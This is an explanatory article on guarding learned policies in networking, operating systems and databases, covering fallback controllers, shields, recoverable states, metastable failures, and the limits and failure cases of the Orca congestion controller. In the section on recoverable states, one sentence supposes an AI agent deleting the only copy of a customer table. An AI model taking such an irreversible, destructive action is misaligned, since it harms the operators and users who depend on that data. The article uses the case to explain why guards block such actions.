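# Runtime safety envelopes for learned algorithms in networking and infrastructure software

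## What learned algorithms do in infrastructure, and why they are guarded

Infrastructure software is software that other programs depend on, such as operating systems, databases, and the code that moves data across networks. It constantly makes small decisions, such as how fast to send data or which task to run next. For most of its history, programmers wrote the rules for these decisions by hand. A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that is fitted to data or experience instead of written by hand. Learned policies often beat hand-written rules on average, but some sometimes fail badly, and a failure in infrastructure software affects every program that depends on it. Engineers therefore surround a learned policy with limits on its actions, checks, simpler rules that can take over, and procedures for releasing it gradually. Each of these mechanisms is called a guard, and together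 they form a runtime safety envelope.

### Four jobs

Congestion control sets how fast a computer sends data over a network that it shares with others. For example, a laptop might be uploading photos over a home connection while someone else is on a video call. The laptop can't measure the link's capacity directly and has only the acknowledgements that the receiver sends back. The round-trip time is the time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement. The congestion window caps the amount of data in flight, meaning sent but not yet acknowledged. The sending rate is roughly the window divided by the round-trip time, so a window of 100 packets of 1,500 bytes, with a round trip of 100 milliseconds, gives about 12 megabits per second. If the window is too large for the link, the surplus packets wait in a buffer in the router. This queueing delay also affects the video call, because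 its packets wait in the same queue. Once the buffer is full, the router drops packets.

The most widely used hand-written rule is Cubic, the default in Linux, Windows and Apple systems. *CUBIC for Fast and Long-Distance Networks* (Xu, Ha and colleagues) specifies that the rule treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion and cuts the window to 0.7 of its size. The window then grows along the curve W(t) = C(t − K)³ + M, where M is the window size at which the loss occurred, t is the time in seconds since growth resumed, K is the time the curve takes to return to M, and C is a constant, normally 0.4. For example, after a loss at 100 packets, the window falls to 70 and K is about 4.2 seconds. Two seconds later the window is back at 96. It grows slowly near 100, the last size known to fill the link, then faster again to find any spare capacity.

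Cubic's practice of treating packet loss as a sign of congestion works less well on some modern paths. Cardwell, Swett and Beshay (2026) point out in *BBR Congestion Control* that a loss may mean only that a short burst overflowed a small buffer. Over a round trip of 100 milliseconds, a loss rate of 1% holds Cubic to about 3 megabits per second, however fast the link is. Where buffers are deep, Cubic keeps filling them, and video calls lag. BBR estimates the path's bandwidth and round-trip time from recent measurements, multiplies the two to find how much data the path itself can hold, and uses that figure to control how much it sends. Both Cubic and BBR are hand-written rules that rest on a programmer's assumption about what losses and delays mean. A learned controller replaces that assumption with a mapping, fitted in training, from recent measurements to a window or a sending rate.

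A video player makes a similar guess when it picks a bitrate for the next few seconds of a film. The streaming service cuts each film into chunks of that length and stores every chunk at several bitrates. When the signal varies, as it does on a train, playback stalls if the player picks too high a bitrate, and the picture is needlessly blurry if it picks too low a one. A buffer-based rule picks a higher bitrate when the player has more seconds of video already stored. Pensieve, which Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh introduced in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (2017), uses a neural network to choose the bitrate. Its average score for viewing quality was 12% to 25% better than that of the best earlier scheme.

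Scheduling and resource assignment determine which task runs on which processor and how much memory it gets. On a laptop exporting a film while its owner types a letter, the typing needs little processor time but needs it within milliseconds. A data centre has the same problem across thousands of machines. Hand-written rules leave room for improvement. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites operating systems that spend up to 500 milliseconds allocating one large block of memory, or leave processor cores idle while tasks wait to run. A learned policy might predict how long a task will run, or how quickly a disk will respond, and place the work accordingly.

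Tuning a database involves several kinds of choices. A shop's database of ten million orders, for example, has many settings, which engineers call knobs, such as how much memory to reserve for recently used data. It may also have indexes, which are sorted lookup structures like the one at the back of a book. An index on customer names lets the database find a customer in about two dozen comparisons instead of reading all ten million rows, but every new order then requires an extra write. The database also needs a query plan for each question, a sequence of steps that produces the answer. To list what one customer bought last week, it can fetch all of that customer's orders and discard the old ones, or fetch last week's orders and discard everyone else's. Which plan is faster depends on the data, and a bad one can be many times slower. Researchers have trained policies to make all of these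 choices.

### Learning from reward

Many learned policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical score for them. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) sets out the standard form. At each step, the policy picks an action based on the state of the environment. The environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, commonly r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the video player, the state includes recent download speeds and the action is the next bitrate. The total reward is the sum of the chunks' bitrates, minus a penalty μ for every second of stalling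 and minus the size of every jump in bitrate. If μ is 4, three chunks at 3, 3 and 1 megabits per second with half a second of stalling score 7 − 2 − 2 = 3, while three chunks at a steady 2 megabits per second with no stalling score 6.

To find out which actions earn the most reward, the learner must sometimes explore, taking actions that do not look best so far. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) note in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that a learner with no model of its environment must try a good deal of unsafe behaviour to learn that it is unsafe. Few operators would allow that on a live network, so the usual practice is to train the policy beforehand, often in a simulator, and install it once training is finished.

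### Why a good average does not settle safety

Learned algorithms are trained to perform well on average, and a high average can hide rare but severe failures. A policy that does 15% better than the old rule in 99 sessions out of 100 and delivers nothing in the hundredth still averages nearly 14% better.

The bad sessions tend to come from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a policy trained on and those it meets in use. A simulator never captures a real network fully, and real networks change as links fail, routes move and new traffic arrives. Rotman and colleagues compared Pensieve with a buffer-based rule on recorded mobile connections from Norway and Belgium and on four artificial sets of network speeds. Pensieve did better when the test conditions matched its training but usually did worse when they differed, sometimes by a large margin. Mao and colleagues had reported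 that Pensieve beat existing schemes even on networks absent from its training. Both findings can be right, since some networks are more unfamiliar than others, and the artificial sets, which draw each speed independently of the one before, are probably harsher than most real connections. But an operator does not know in advance how unfamiliar the next network will be, and the standard guarantees of learning theory hold only when training and test data come from the same distribution.

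The reward is another difficulty because designers can hardly include every bad system state in its formula, as Saxena and colleagues observe. The video score above has no term for the viewer's monthly data allowance or for other people on the same connection, so nothing in training discourages a policy from using up either. Even when the formula includes a bad outcome, that outcome only lowers the score, so the best-scoring policy will sometimes allow it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. This is acceptable for a blurred picture but not for allocating more memory than the machine has.

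Neural networks are also opaque. An engineer who wants to know why Cubic halted an upload can read the rule and replay the arithmetic, but a neural network's many thousand fitted numbers provide no such explanation. In a busy operating system, it may also be impossible to recreate the exact inputs that led to the failure. Saxena and colleagues also worry that a hostile program could feed the model inputs that push it into decisions harmful to everyone else.

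Finally, a policy's decisions change its own later inputs. Suppose a learned congestion controller cuts its window sharply after a burst of losses. Because it now sends little, it measures a low delivery rate, which looks much like a slow link that calls for a small window. In this way, small errors can lead the system into states that never came up in training, where its next decision is more likely to be wrong too. Saxena and colleagues cite a failure of this kind, in which a learned controller's use of the available bandwidth drops suddenly and does not recover.

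Hand-written rules also violate requirements, and Saxena and colleagues concede that learned policies face a stricter standard. They compare learned policies to driverless cars, which people judge more harshly than human drivers. The stricter standard seems defensible to the extent that engineers have had years to learn where hand-written rules fail, and can read the rules when they do.

### The Simplex architecture

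Most guards follow the Simplex architecture, a pattern that control engineers developed for aircraft and factories. A complex controller runs the system. If a requirement is broken or about to break, code called a monitor hands control to a simple controller that engineers trust. When the complex controller is a learned policy, the simple one is the fallback policy. The best-known description of the pattern is "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha.

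The original purpose of Simplex was to upgrade software safely. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to replace control programs without stopping the plant. The standard protection at the time was to run several copies of a program and take a majority vote. With voting, even a good upgrade has no effect if it is installed on only a minority of the copies, and an upgrade to the majority brings the system down if it contains a bug. Simplex lets the versions differ, as long as each satisfies the same stated requirements.

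*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but could not prove a fast one correct. They can still use the fast one with safeguards. A small verified layer lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, a timer sets a deadline, and a quick pass through the result checks that the items are in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the items instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and the worst-case delay is bounded.

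A finished list is easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct, so for controllers Simplex examines where the command would lead. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a car three metres from a wall and moving towards it at three metres per second. The car is safe now but at that speed will hit the wall in a second, so the monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent the crash. In a laboratory version with a rod balanced on a moving cart, the designers calculated two limits on the rod's angle and the cart's position. Beyond the outer limit the rod would fall, and within the tighter one the complex controller could stay in charge. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 follows the same principle. Its normal controller is new and elaborate, its secondary controller uses control laws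 from the older 747, and under the normal controller the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

The guarantee holds only if the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one and the simple one gets processor time when needed. On a shared machine, a learned policy that overruns could starve the simple component that should replace it. Crenshaw adds that Simplex protects only properties that the system can measure, and only against faults that somebody anticipated. A broken sensor would have defeated it in the balancing experiment.

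The pattern has carried over to learned controllers with little change. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the primary controller may be a neural network or a human pilot. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor also returns control to the primary controller once the system is safe and stable. The rule for switching is hard to get right, and according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), it can only be as good as the designer's account of the states from which the simple controller can recover. Abrupt switching is also a problem when the policy is still learning, because the policy gets little information about an action that the fallback replaced. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), Cao, Zhao and colleagues,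 including Sha, blend the two controllers instead. The system carries out (1 − λ) times the learned action plus λ times the safe one, with λ rising from 0 to 1 as danger approaches. This kind of averaging is possible for a sending rate but not for a decision to drop an index.

### Where a guard can sit

An input guard compares incoming measurements with the training data, for instance by range and quartiles, and disables the learned policy when the two diverge. It can act before any harm occurs, but it also raises false alarms, because a policy sometimes works well in unfamiliar conditions.

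An output guard checks a policy's chosen action before it takes effect. It can stop the policy from assigning a task to a processor that does not exist, or from reading ahead in a file past the program's memory limit. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish shields that remove unsafe actions from the policy's options before it chooses from shields that replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Both kinds work only if someone can specify which actions are unsafe, and a permitted action can still be a poor choice.

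Guards on system behaviour measure results without examining the model. They track measures such as response times, how long a task has waited, and whether a cache does better than one that discards items at random. These guards catch failures that nobody anticipated, provided the failure affects the quantity measured, but they trigger only after something has gone wrong.

Operators can also build guards into the release process by installing a new policy on a few machines first and widening its use only while the measurements stay good. This limits the damage but cannot reveal a fault whose trigger never occurs during the trial. Sha and colleagues proposed in 1995 that a new component start out under close monitoring and built-in safety checks, some of which engineers could remove as the risk fell.

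Networks, operating systems and databases usually had a working rule before anyone trained a policy to improve on it, so they have a fallback available, whereas the designers of a vehicle or robot may have to invent a trustworthy one. Saxena and colleagues note that most systems that use learned policies also keep the old ones, and these can often start making decisions immediately because most operating-system rules need little history.

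The old rule offers weaker assurance than Sha's verified controller, though. Cubic is trusted because of experience. Xu and colleagues record that operating systems adopted it without the evaluation that the internet's standards body sets out for new congestion control, and that more than a decade of use later justified the choice. Falling back to Cubic therefore restores familiar behaviour, including its faults. The fallback also starts from whatever state the learned policy left. An overfull network queue drains soon after a more cautious rule takes over, but a deleted index on a large table can take hours to rebuild, and the database has to answer queries without it in the meantime.

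## Defining safe states in a discrete system

A fallback policy starts from whatever state the learned policy left the system in, so an engineer has to decide which states are acceptable before building any guard. In infrastructure software, the state is mostly a set of discrete values, such as the number of requests in each queue, the memory each task holds, each configuration setting and the version of each program on each machine. A state is safe if it breaks no stated requirement. The kind of guard a requirement needs depends largely on when the guard can check it.

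### What a guard can check, and when

A hard invariant is a requirement that must hold at every moment. For example, a machine must never allocate more memory than it has. If tasks hold 60 of its 64 gigabytes and a learned policy proposes to give another task 6, a guard can add up the numbers and block the allocation before it happens. Some invariants also depend on the past. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. A scheduler might have to leave a task on its new processor for some milliseconds after moving it. A guard can check such rules in advance too, provided the state includes a timer.

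A service-level objective is a measurable performance target, such as answering 99% of requests within 100 milliseconds. If 100,000 requests arrive in an hour, 1,000 of them can be late without violating the objective. Whether an action will violate the objective depends on traffic that has not arrived yet, so a guard can estimate the effect beforehand but can measure it only afterwards.

Liveness requirements state that something must eventually happen, for instance that every waiting task eventually runs. A scheduler that always runs short tasks first may leave a long one waiting forever. A monitor can never detect a definite violation, because the task might still run next however long it has waited. Engineers therefore usually substitute a deadline, such as two seconds. A monitor can detect a missed deadline, and a scheduler can prevent one by moving a task to the front when its time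 is nearly up. But the deadline is a stronger requirement and may be impossible to meet. If 300 tasks of 10 milliseconds each are waiting for one processor, the last will take three seconds to finish, whatever the order.

### Recoverable states

In physical control, the distance to danger usually shrinks smoothly. At three metres per second, Crenshaw's car gets only three millimetres closer to the wall in a millisecond, so frequent readings will reveal the danger in advance. Control engineers use this property in control barrier functions, formulas that measure the remaining margin and limit how fast an action may reduce it. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) points out that such methods tend to assume smooth, known equations of motion.

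A queue behaves a little like the car, because it can grow only as fast as requests arrive, but a setting can jump to a new value at once. Suppose a policy raises a database's memory reservation from 40 to 70 gigabytes on a machine that has 64. Every measurement is normal until the database restarts, and then it fails to start. No alarm threshold would have helped, so a guard has to check the change before it takes effect.

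Other changes leave the system working but make its fallback unusable. Suppose a service has three safe states. In state A, it runs the old version of a program. In B, it runs the new version on the old data format. In C, the new version has converted the data to a format that the old version cannot read. The fallback is to reinstall the old version, which works from A and B but breaks the service from C.

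A recoverable state is a safe state from which the fallback policy can keep the system safe. Let S be the set of safe states, and let F(s) be the set of all states that might follow state s when the fallback is in control. The recoverable set R is the largest subset of S such that F(s) lies inside R for every s in R. If the number of states is finite, a program can find R by starting with all of S, deleting every state from which the fallback might lead outside the set, and repeating until a pass deletes nothing. In the example, the first pass deletes C and the second deletes nothing, so R contains A and B. The guard must therefore stop the data conversion, even though it leads to a safe state. Alternatively, the engineers could write a fallback that keeps the new version and switches off its new features, which might make C recoverable.

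The learned policy may then take an action only if every state that might result is in R. If the system starts in R, it stays there, because the permitted actions and the fallback both keep it in R. An irreversible action, such as an AI agent deleting the only copy of a customer table, fails this test if the requirements include keeping the table.

Computing all of R is often impractical, so some methods test one state at a time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) counts a state as recoverable if the fallback can safely bring the system, within a fixed number of steps, into a set of states where the fallback can keep it indefinitely. Before each learned action, the guard simulates the fallback from the state the action would produce. The test is cautious because it rejects states from which recovery would take longer. Banerjee and colleagues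 use the same test but assume that each action has a single known outcome. Traffic on a live system varies, so an engineer would have to simulate the heaviest load the system is supposed to survive.

### Computing the permitted actions in advance

Shielding computes the permitted actions before the system runs. In the method of Alshiekh and colleagues, the engineer supplies the requirements and a finite model of the environment, which lists what might happen after each action. An algorithm combines them into a game between the controller and the environment, which the controller loses if the system ever enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing no matter what the environment does. It contains every recoverable state and possibly others, because the controller may use any strategy, not just one particular fallback. The shield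 permits exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system in the winning region.

The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and zero to one litre a second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of the fastest inflow could add 6 litres and fill the tank.

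Computing a shield in advance is impractical for large systems because it requires analysing every action in every reachable state, as Könighofer and colleagues explain. Ten servers, each with 0 to 500 requests waiting, have 501¹⁰ possible combinations of queue lengths, or about 10²⁷, and each on-off setting doubles that number. A model of a single server needs only 501 queue states, but it cannot represent a requirement that involves all ten. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a problem into smaller models that share information, and computes their shields in parallel. A shield can also be computed while the system runs by analysing only the next few steps, but Könighofer and colleagues note that their version has no guaranteed finishing time. This makes it unsuitable for many decisions about packets and processor time,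 which cannot wait for an answer.

Building the model is also an obstacle. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, report that practitioners have made little use of shielding, partly because building a model takes expertise that few of them have. Their library removes much of the programming work, but users still have to write the model for any environment other than the practice ones it includes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) learns the model from data, but assumes that the engineer already has a backup controller and a set of states in which that controller can hold the system. The guarantee of Alshiekh and colleagues no longer applies if the real environment does something that a hand-built model excludes, such as producing a traffic surge larger than anyone modelled.

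Pranger and Könighofer's shields can also tolerate some risk. They permit an action if the probability of a later violation, assuming the safest choices from then on, is below a threshold such as 5%. When no action qualifies, the shield permits the least risky one. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risks can add up. If twenty decisions each carried an independent 5% risk, the chance of at least one violation would be 64%. Such accumulated risk may be acceptable for a service-level objective, but hardly for an invariant that must always hold.

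### A queue with a deadline

For a single queue, an engineer can do the calculation by hand. Suppose a learned policy divides requests among several servers, one of which handles 1,000 requests a second in order of arrival and must answer each within 500 milliseconds. A request that joins behind 500 others waits 500 milliseconds, so the queue may hold 500. If the policy mistakenly sends this server 1,600 requests a second, the queue grows by 600 a second. Detecting the problem and switching to the fallback takes 150 milliseconds, during which the queue grows by another 90, so the alarm threshold must be 410. If the fallback then sends 700 requests a second, the queue shrinks by 300 a second and takes about 1.3 seconds to drain from 500 to 100.

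With the learned policy sending at this rate, a queue of 450 is safe because every answer is still on time, but it is no longer recoverable because the queue will pass 500 before the fallback can act. In general, the alarm level is μD − (λ − μ)τ, where μ is the server's processing rate, D is the deadline, λ is the policy's highest possible sending rate, and τ is the delay in detecting and switching. If the policy could send 3,000 requests a second, the alarm would have to sound at 200. Above about 4,300 a second, even an empty queue would pass 500 during the delay, so no alarm on queue length could work, and the engineer would have to cap the sending rate as well.

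The fallback also needs spare capacity on other servers for the requests it diverts. With ten such servers and 9,000 requests a second, it can send 700 to the overloaded server and about 922 to each of the others. If total demand is 10,500, the queues together grow by 500 requests a second however the fallback distributes the requests, and ten empty queues reach their limits within ten seconds. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) uses a fallback that sends each request to the shortest queue. The guarantee that this drains the queues holds only if the system as a whole is not overloaded.

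When total demand exceeds total capacity, operators have to add servers or shed load by refusing some requests. The system then can't both answer every request and meet the deadline, so the specification should state which requirement takes priority. *Mitigating Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zha and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy trained on existing logs to decide how much load to shed. The policy outperformed hand-written rules in a Java computing service. Such a policy needs its own guards because refusing too many requests is also a failure.

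### When overload outlasts its cause

An overload can persist even after demand has fallen back below capacity. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls such cases metastable failures and sets out a common framework for them. Repeated requests are a frequent cause. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. Clients resend each unanswered request every four steps. The system recovers from a small surge in demand, but after a larger one the backlog keeps growing even when new requests have returned to 30 per step. The server spends much of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered, so new requests wait longer and clients send still more repeats.

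The same effect would change the alarm level in the queue example. Suppose clients resend any request not answered within 400 milliseconds, and the server processes both copies. Once the queue stays above 400, every request arrives at least twice, so the fallback's 700 requests a second become at least 1,400 and the queue grows under the fallback too. The recoverable set therefore shrinks, with its limit falling from 500 to 400, even though the server and the learned policy are unchanged. The alarm then has to sound at 310.

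Such failures are common enough to plan for. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, nearly all found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days. About 45% of the triggers were either undetected bugs or engineers' errors such as faulty configuration changes. These shares are rough because the sample leaves out failures that companies chose not to publish, and the researchers had to use their judgement where reports gave few details.

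Operators often accept the risk because it saves money. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database. A learned policy rewarded for efficiency is likely to move a system toward the same risk, because the efficiency gains raise its reward every day and the failure may never occur in training. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulation to predict the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable.

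Farahbakhsh and colleagues also offer a test for ruling out metastable failures. They give each component a number that is zero when the component is in a good state and positive otherwise. For the server, the number is the amount by which the queue exceeds what it can process in one step. A component's actions must never raise its own number, but they can raise a neighbour's or keep it from falling. The researchers prove that, within the model, a metastable failure requires a cycle of components that can disturb one another in this way, so an engineer can rule out these failures by showing that no such cycle exists. A learned policy fits poorly into this scheme, because nobody can assume that its actions never raise its own component's number.

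A cycle does not always lead to failure. In the simulated system, the failure disappears if the server handles new requests before retries, or if the client waits longer before each retry. Either change enlarges the recoverable set without altering the learned policy. A liveness problem remains, since a monitor cannot distinguish a very slow recovery from none at all. A deadline helps here too. The queue in the example should drain to 100 in 1.3 seconds, so the system should start refusing requests if the queue is still above 100 after three seconds.

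### Learning the safe region from a live network

The calculations so far assume that the system's response to each action is known. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) addresses a case where it is unknown. A cloud radio access network is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to base stations, with much of the signal processing running on shared servers. Its settings affect speed, delay and power use in ways that are hard to predict. The paper defines the safe region as the set of settings that satisfy the specification with at least a given probability.

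The method first measures the network under its normal settings. It combines these measurements with a causal graph, whose 367 links show which of 220 variables influence which, to make a first estimate of the safe region. The graph lets the method separate, for example, the effect of a processor allocation from the effect of the traffic at the time. The method then tries new settings inside the estimated region, choosing those with the most uncertainty per unit of cost. After each trial, it updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty for untried settings. The estimated region expands as the uncertainty falls.

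Hammar and colleagues tested this on a 5G testbed with four software base stations running on two physical servers, after 168 hours of passive measurement. In one task, the method had to find processor allocations that kept speeds above 5 megabits per second in both directions and power below 95 watts for 20 steps. In the other, it had to find how much the load on neighbouring cells may differ before one hands a phone to the other, while keeping variation in packet delay below 3.75 milliseconds. The causal starting estimate made learning about ten times as efficient in the handover task. It made little difference in the processor task, because the passive data covered only allocations between 0.6 and 1.0 cores, out of a possible 0.3 to 3.

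In a separate simulation with a response-time limit of 50 milliseconds, the method made about 6 unsafe trials before it converged, compared with more than 60,000 for two established safe reinforcement learning algorithms. The comparison is somewhat uneven because those algorithms search for one good policy rather than map the whole region. When the load changed over time, the method made about 20 unsafe trials.

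The guarantees are probabilistic. On the testbed, a setting counted as safe if it met the specification at least 80% of the time, and the method aimed for 70% confidence that the whole estimated region was safe. Those levels may be adequate for network speed but are far too low for a memory limit. The proofs also assume independent measurements, and the convergence proof assumes that the network's behaviour stays the same. The method learns which settings work, but not which states the fallback can recover from. If a trial set off a metastable failure, restoring the old setting would not end it. This is a good reason to run the trials on a copy of the network first, an option Hammar and colleagues suggest.

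### What queue length can miss

The condition that matters is often hard to measure, so a monitor has to watch something related to it. For their load balancer, Mao and colleagues want the long-run rate of requests to stay below the rate at which the servers can process them. They cannot measure this directly, so they set a limit on the length of the longest queue. They call this a conservative proxy because an overloaded server's queue will eventually exceed any limit.

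This reasoning holds only if the queue can keep growing and contains all the waiting work. If the server discards requests once 400 are waiting, the queue never reaches 410, so the alarm doesn't trigger even though users get errors. Requests may also be waiting in a network buffer or another service, where they aren't counted. Even an accurate count doesn't measure how much work each request involves. A hundred requests of 1 millisecond each take a tenth of a second, while a hundred of 50 milliseconds each take five seconds, ten times the deadline in the example.

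A broken server that rejects every request immediately always has an empty queue, so a fallback that favours the shortest queue will send it most of the traffic. An engineer can catch this by counting the distinct requests that each server answers correctly, which also reveals a server that is busy with repeated requests. The age of the oldest waiting request shows when a short queue is full of slow work. Even these measurements might have missed a metastable failure that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe at a large gaming platform, where the number of active servers kept rising and falling.

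## Limiting what a learned congestion controller may do

A congestion controller is easier to make safe than a database or an overloaded service, because a fallback policy can usually restore a sensible sending rate within seconds. Until it does, downloads may slow or calls may freeze. An engineer can try to reduce that harm by keeping every action within a known factor of what a trusted rule would have done. Orca, a controller that Abbasloo, Yen and Chao published in 2020, has such a limit, and other researchers have since recorded how the limit fails.

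### Orca's limit

*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), later published as *Canopy*, describes Orca, which runs two controllers on one connection. Cubic makes fine adjustments to the congestion window, as it would on its own. At regular intervals, a neural network takes recent measurements as input, including throughput, loss rate and queueing delay, and outputs a number a between −1 and 1. Orca then sets the window to 2^(2a) times the one Cubic proposes. An a of 0 leaves Cubic's window unchanged, −1 cuts it to a quarter, and 1 makes it four times as large.

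Suppose the link carries 100 megabits per second and the round trip takes 40 milliseconds. The path then holds 4 megabits, or about 333 packets of 1,500 bytes, which is the ideal window. If Cubic sets the window to this size, Orca can change it to anything from 83 to 1,333 packets. A window of 83 packets uses a quarter of the link. With a window of 1,333, the extra 1,000 packets wait in the router, which needs 120 milliseconds to send them, so the round trip grows from 40 to 160 milliseconds for everyone who shares the queue. If the router can buffer only 333 packets, it drops the other 667 or so.

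These figures depend on the window Cubic computes. Just after a loss, Cubic would compute 233 packets, making the lower limit 58, a quarter of that. If Cubic has already filled a deep buffer and computes 1,000, the neural network may set the window as high as 4,000. The limit also does little to protect other users. Two connections with the same round-trip time share a link roughly in proportion to their windows. If Cubic would give both the same window and Orca quadruples its own, Orca takes about 80% of the link, provided the buffer can hold the extra packets.

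Within these limits, Orca often does well. Its designers, Yen, Abbasloo and Chao, later compared 14 learned controllers in *Computers Can Learn from the Heuristic Designs and Master Internet Congestion Control* (2023). They counted a controller as a winner of a test if its score came within 10% of the best. When a connection had the link to itself, the score was throughput squared divided by delay, and Orca won 34% of the tests, the second-highest rate. When the connection shared the link with a Cubic connection, the score measured how close the controller came to a fair share of the link, and Orca, whose original reward did not address sharing, won only 18%.

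### How repeated decisions escape the limit

Yang and colleagues trained Orca by its published procedure and ran it on 18 artificial traces of link capacity, with sudden and frequent changes, and four recorded ones, including traces from commercial mobile networks. They then added a random error of up to 5% to the queueing delay that the neural network received. Errors of this size are ordinary, because receivers sometimes delay their acknowledgements and acknowledgements can queue on the way back. On one artificial trace, Orca used most of the capacity without the error, but with it kept the congestion window small even when the delay was close to its minimum, which indicates spare capacity. Across the traces, the error lowered Orca's use of the link by up to 18%, though it improved performance on some traces where Orca had been doing badly.

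On another artificial trace, Orca failed without any added error. About 17 seconds in, delays were low and Cubic raised the window above 100 packets. The neural network kept cutting it below 50, and the sending rate stayed far below the link's capacity for a long time. Going from just over 100 to just under 50 takes a multiplier of about one half, which is well inside the permitted range.

In this design, a limit on each decision may still let the window fall much further over several decisions. In the modified Linux kernel that Yang and colleagues describe, Cubic uses the window that the neural network has computed. If Cubic continues from that window, its next proposal already includes the last cut, and the next multiplier cuts it again. If Cubic enlarges the window by a factor g between decisions and the multiplier is m, each round multiplies the window by gm, so the window shrinks whenever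 gm is below 1.

Outside its start-up phase, Cubic's specification lets the window grow by at most half in one round trip. If the neural network acts once per round trip, any multiplier below two-thirds shrinks the window every time. With the strongest permitted cut, the window in the example falls from 333 packets to 83, 31 and then 12. After three decisions, a link of 100 megabits per second carries about 3.5 megabits per second. If gm equals 1, the window stays at its current size, however low. The recorded failure looks like this case, with Cubic roughly doubling the window and the neural network halving it. The paper does not give this arithmetic, which would not apply if Cubic kept a separate window that the neural network could not alter.

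One possible repair is to keep a separate window computed by Cubic, but Cubic responds to losses, and losses depend on what the connection actually sends. If the connection sent much more slowly than Cubic would, the Cubic calculation would register few losses and its window would keep growing until it was a poor estimate of what the network can carry. Limiting the combined effect of recent decisions avoids this problem. For example, the engineer could require the product of all multipliers in the last second to stay between a quarter and four. The window could still fall too low, but that would take seconds instead of three round trips, which gives a monitor time to detect it. Yang and colleagues instead changed the training, rewarding the controller for provably meeting requirements such as not cutting the window when delays are low.

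Their artificial traces show what the limit allows but not how often a real connection would be harmed. Adding errors directly to a controller's inputs can also produce combinations that could never arise on a real network. *CCLab* (2026) therefore describes an adversary that changes network conditions, such as the link's bandwidth, within bounds, and the controller's inputs change as a result. The same tests also work on hand-written controllers, and the six controllers tested include Orca and four hand-written ones, one of which is Cubic.

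### Searching for avoidable failures

A low score reveals a fault in a controller only if a better score was possible. Every controller fails on a mobile link that has lost its signal, for example. ReGuard, the system presented in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026), therefore searches for conditions with high regret, meaning those in which a policy performs far worse than the best available policy would have.

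A scenario e is a sequence of network conditions, such as the bandwidth, loss rate and delay at each step. Let J(π, e) be the expected total reward of policy π in that scenario, and let Π be a set of reference policies. The regret of the learned policy π is then

R(e) = max J(π′, e) − J(π, e), with the maximum over all π′ in Π.

ReGuard trains a separate reinforcement learning program to find scenarios that make this number large. At each step, the program observes how the controller has responded, chooses the next network conditions, and receives the resulting regret as its reward. The operator limits the search, for instance by capping the loss rate or how fast capacity can change. The search requires running the controller but not access to its internals.

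Hè and colleagues tested three learned policies: Pensieve, which chooses video bitrates; Park, which assigns jobs to ten servers of different speeds; and Sage, a congestion controller. Yen and colleagues introduced Sage in a 2023 paper and trained it on records of 13 hand-written controllers running in more than 1,000 emulated network environments. Sage does not run on top of Cubic. It outputs the ratio of the next window to the last one, so small errors can compound.

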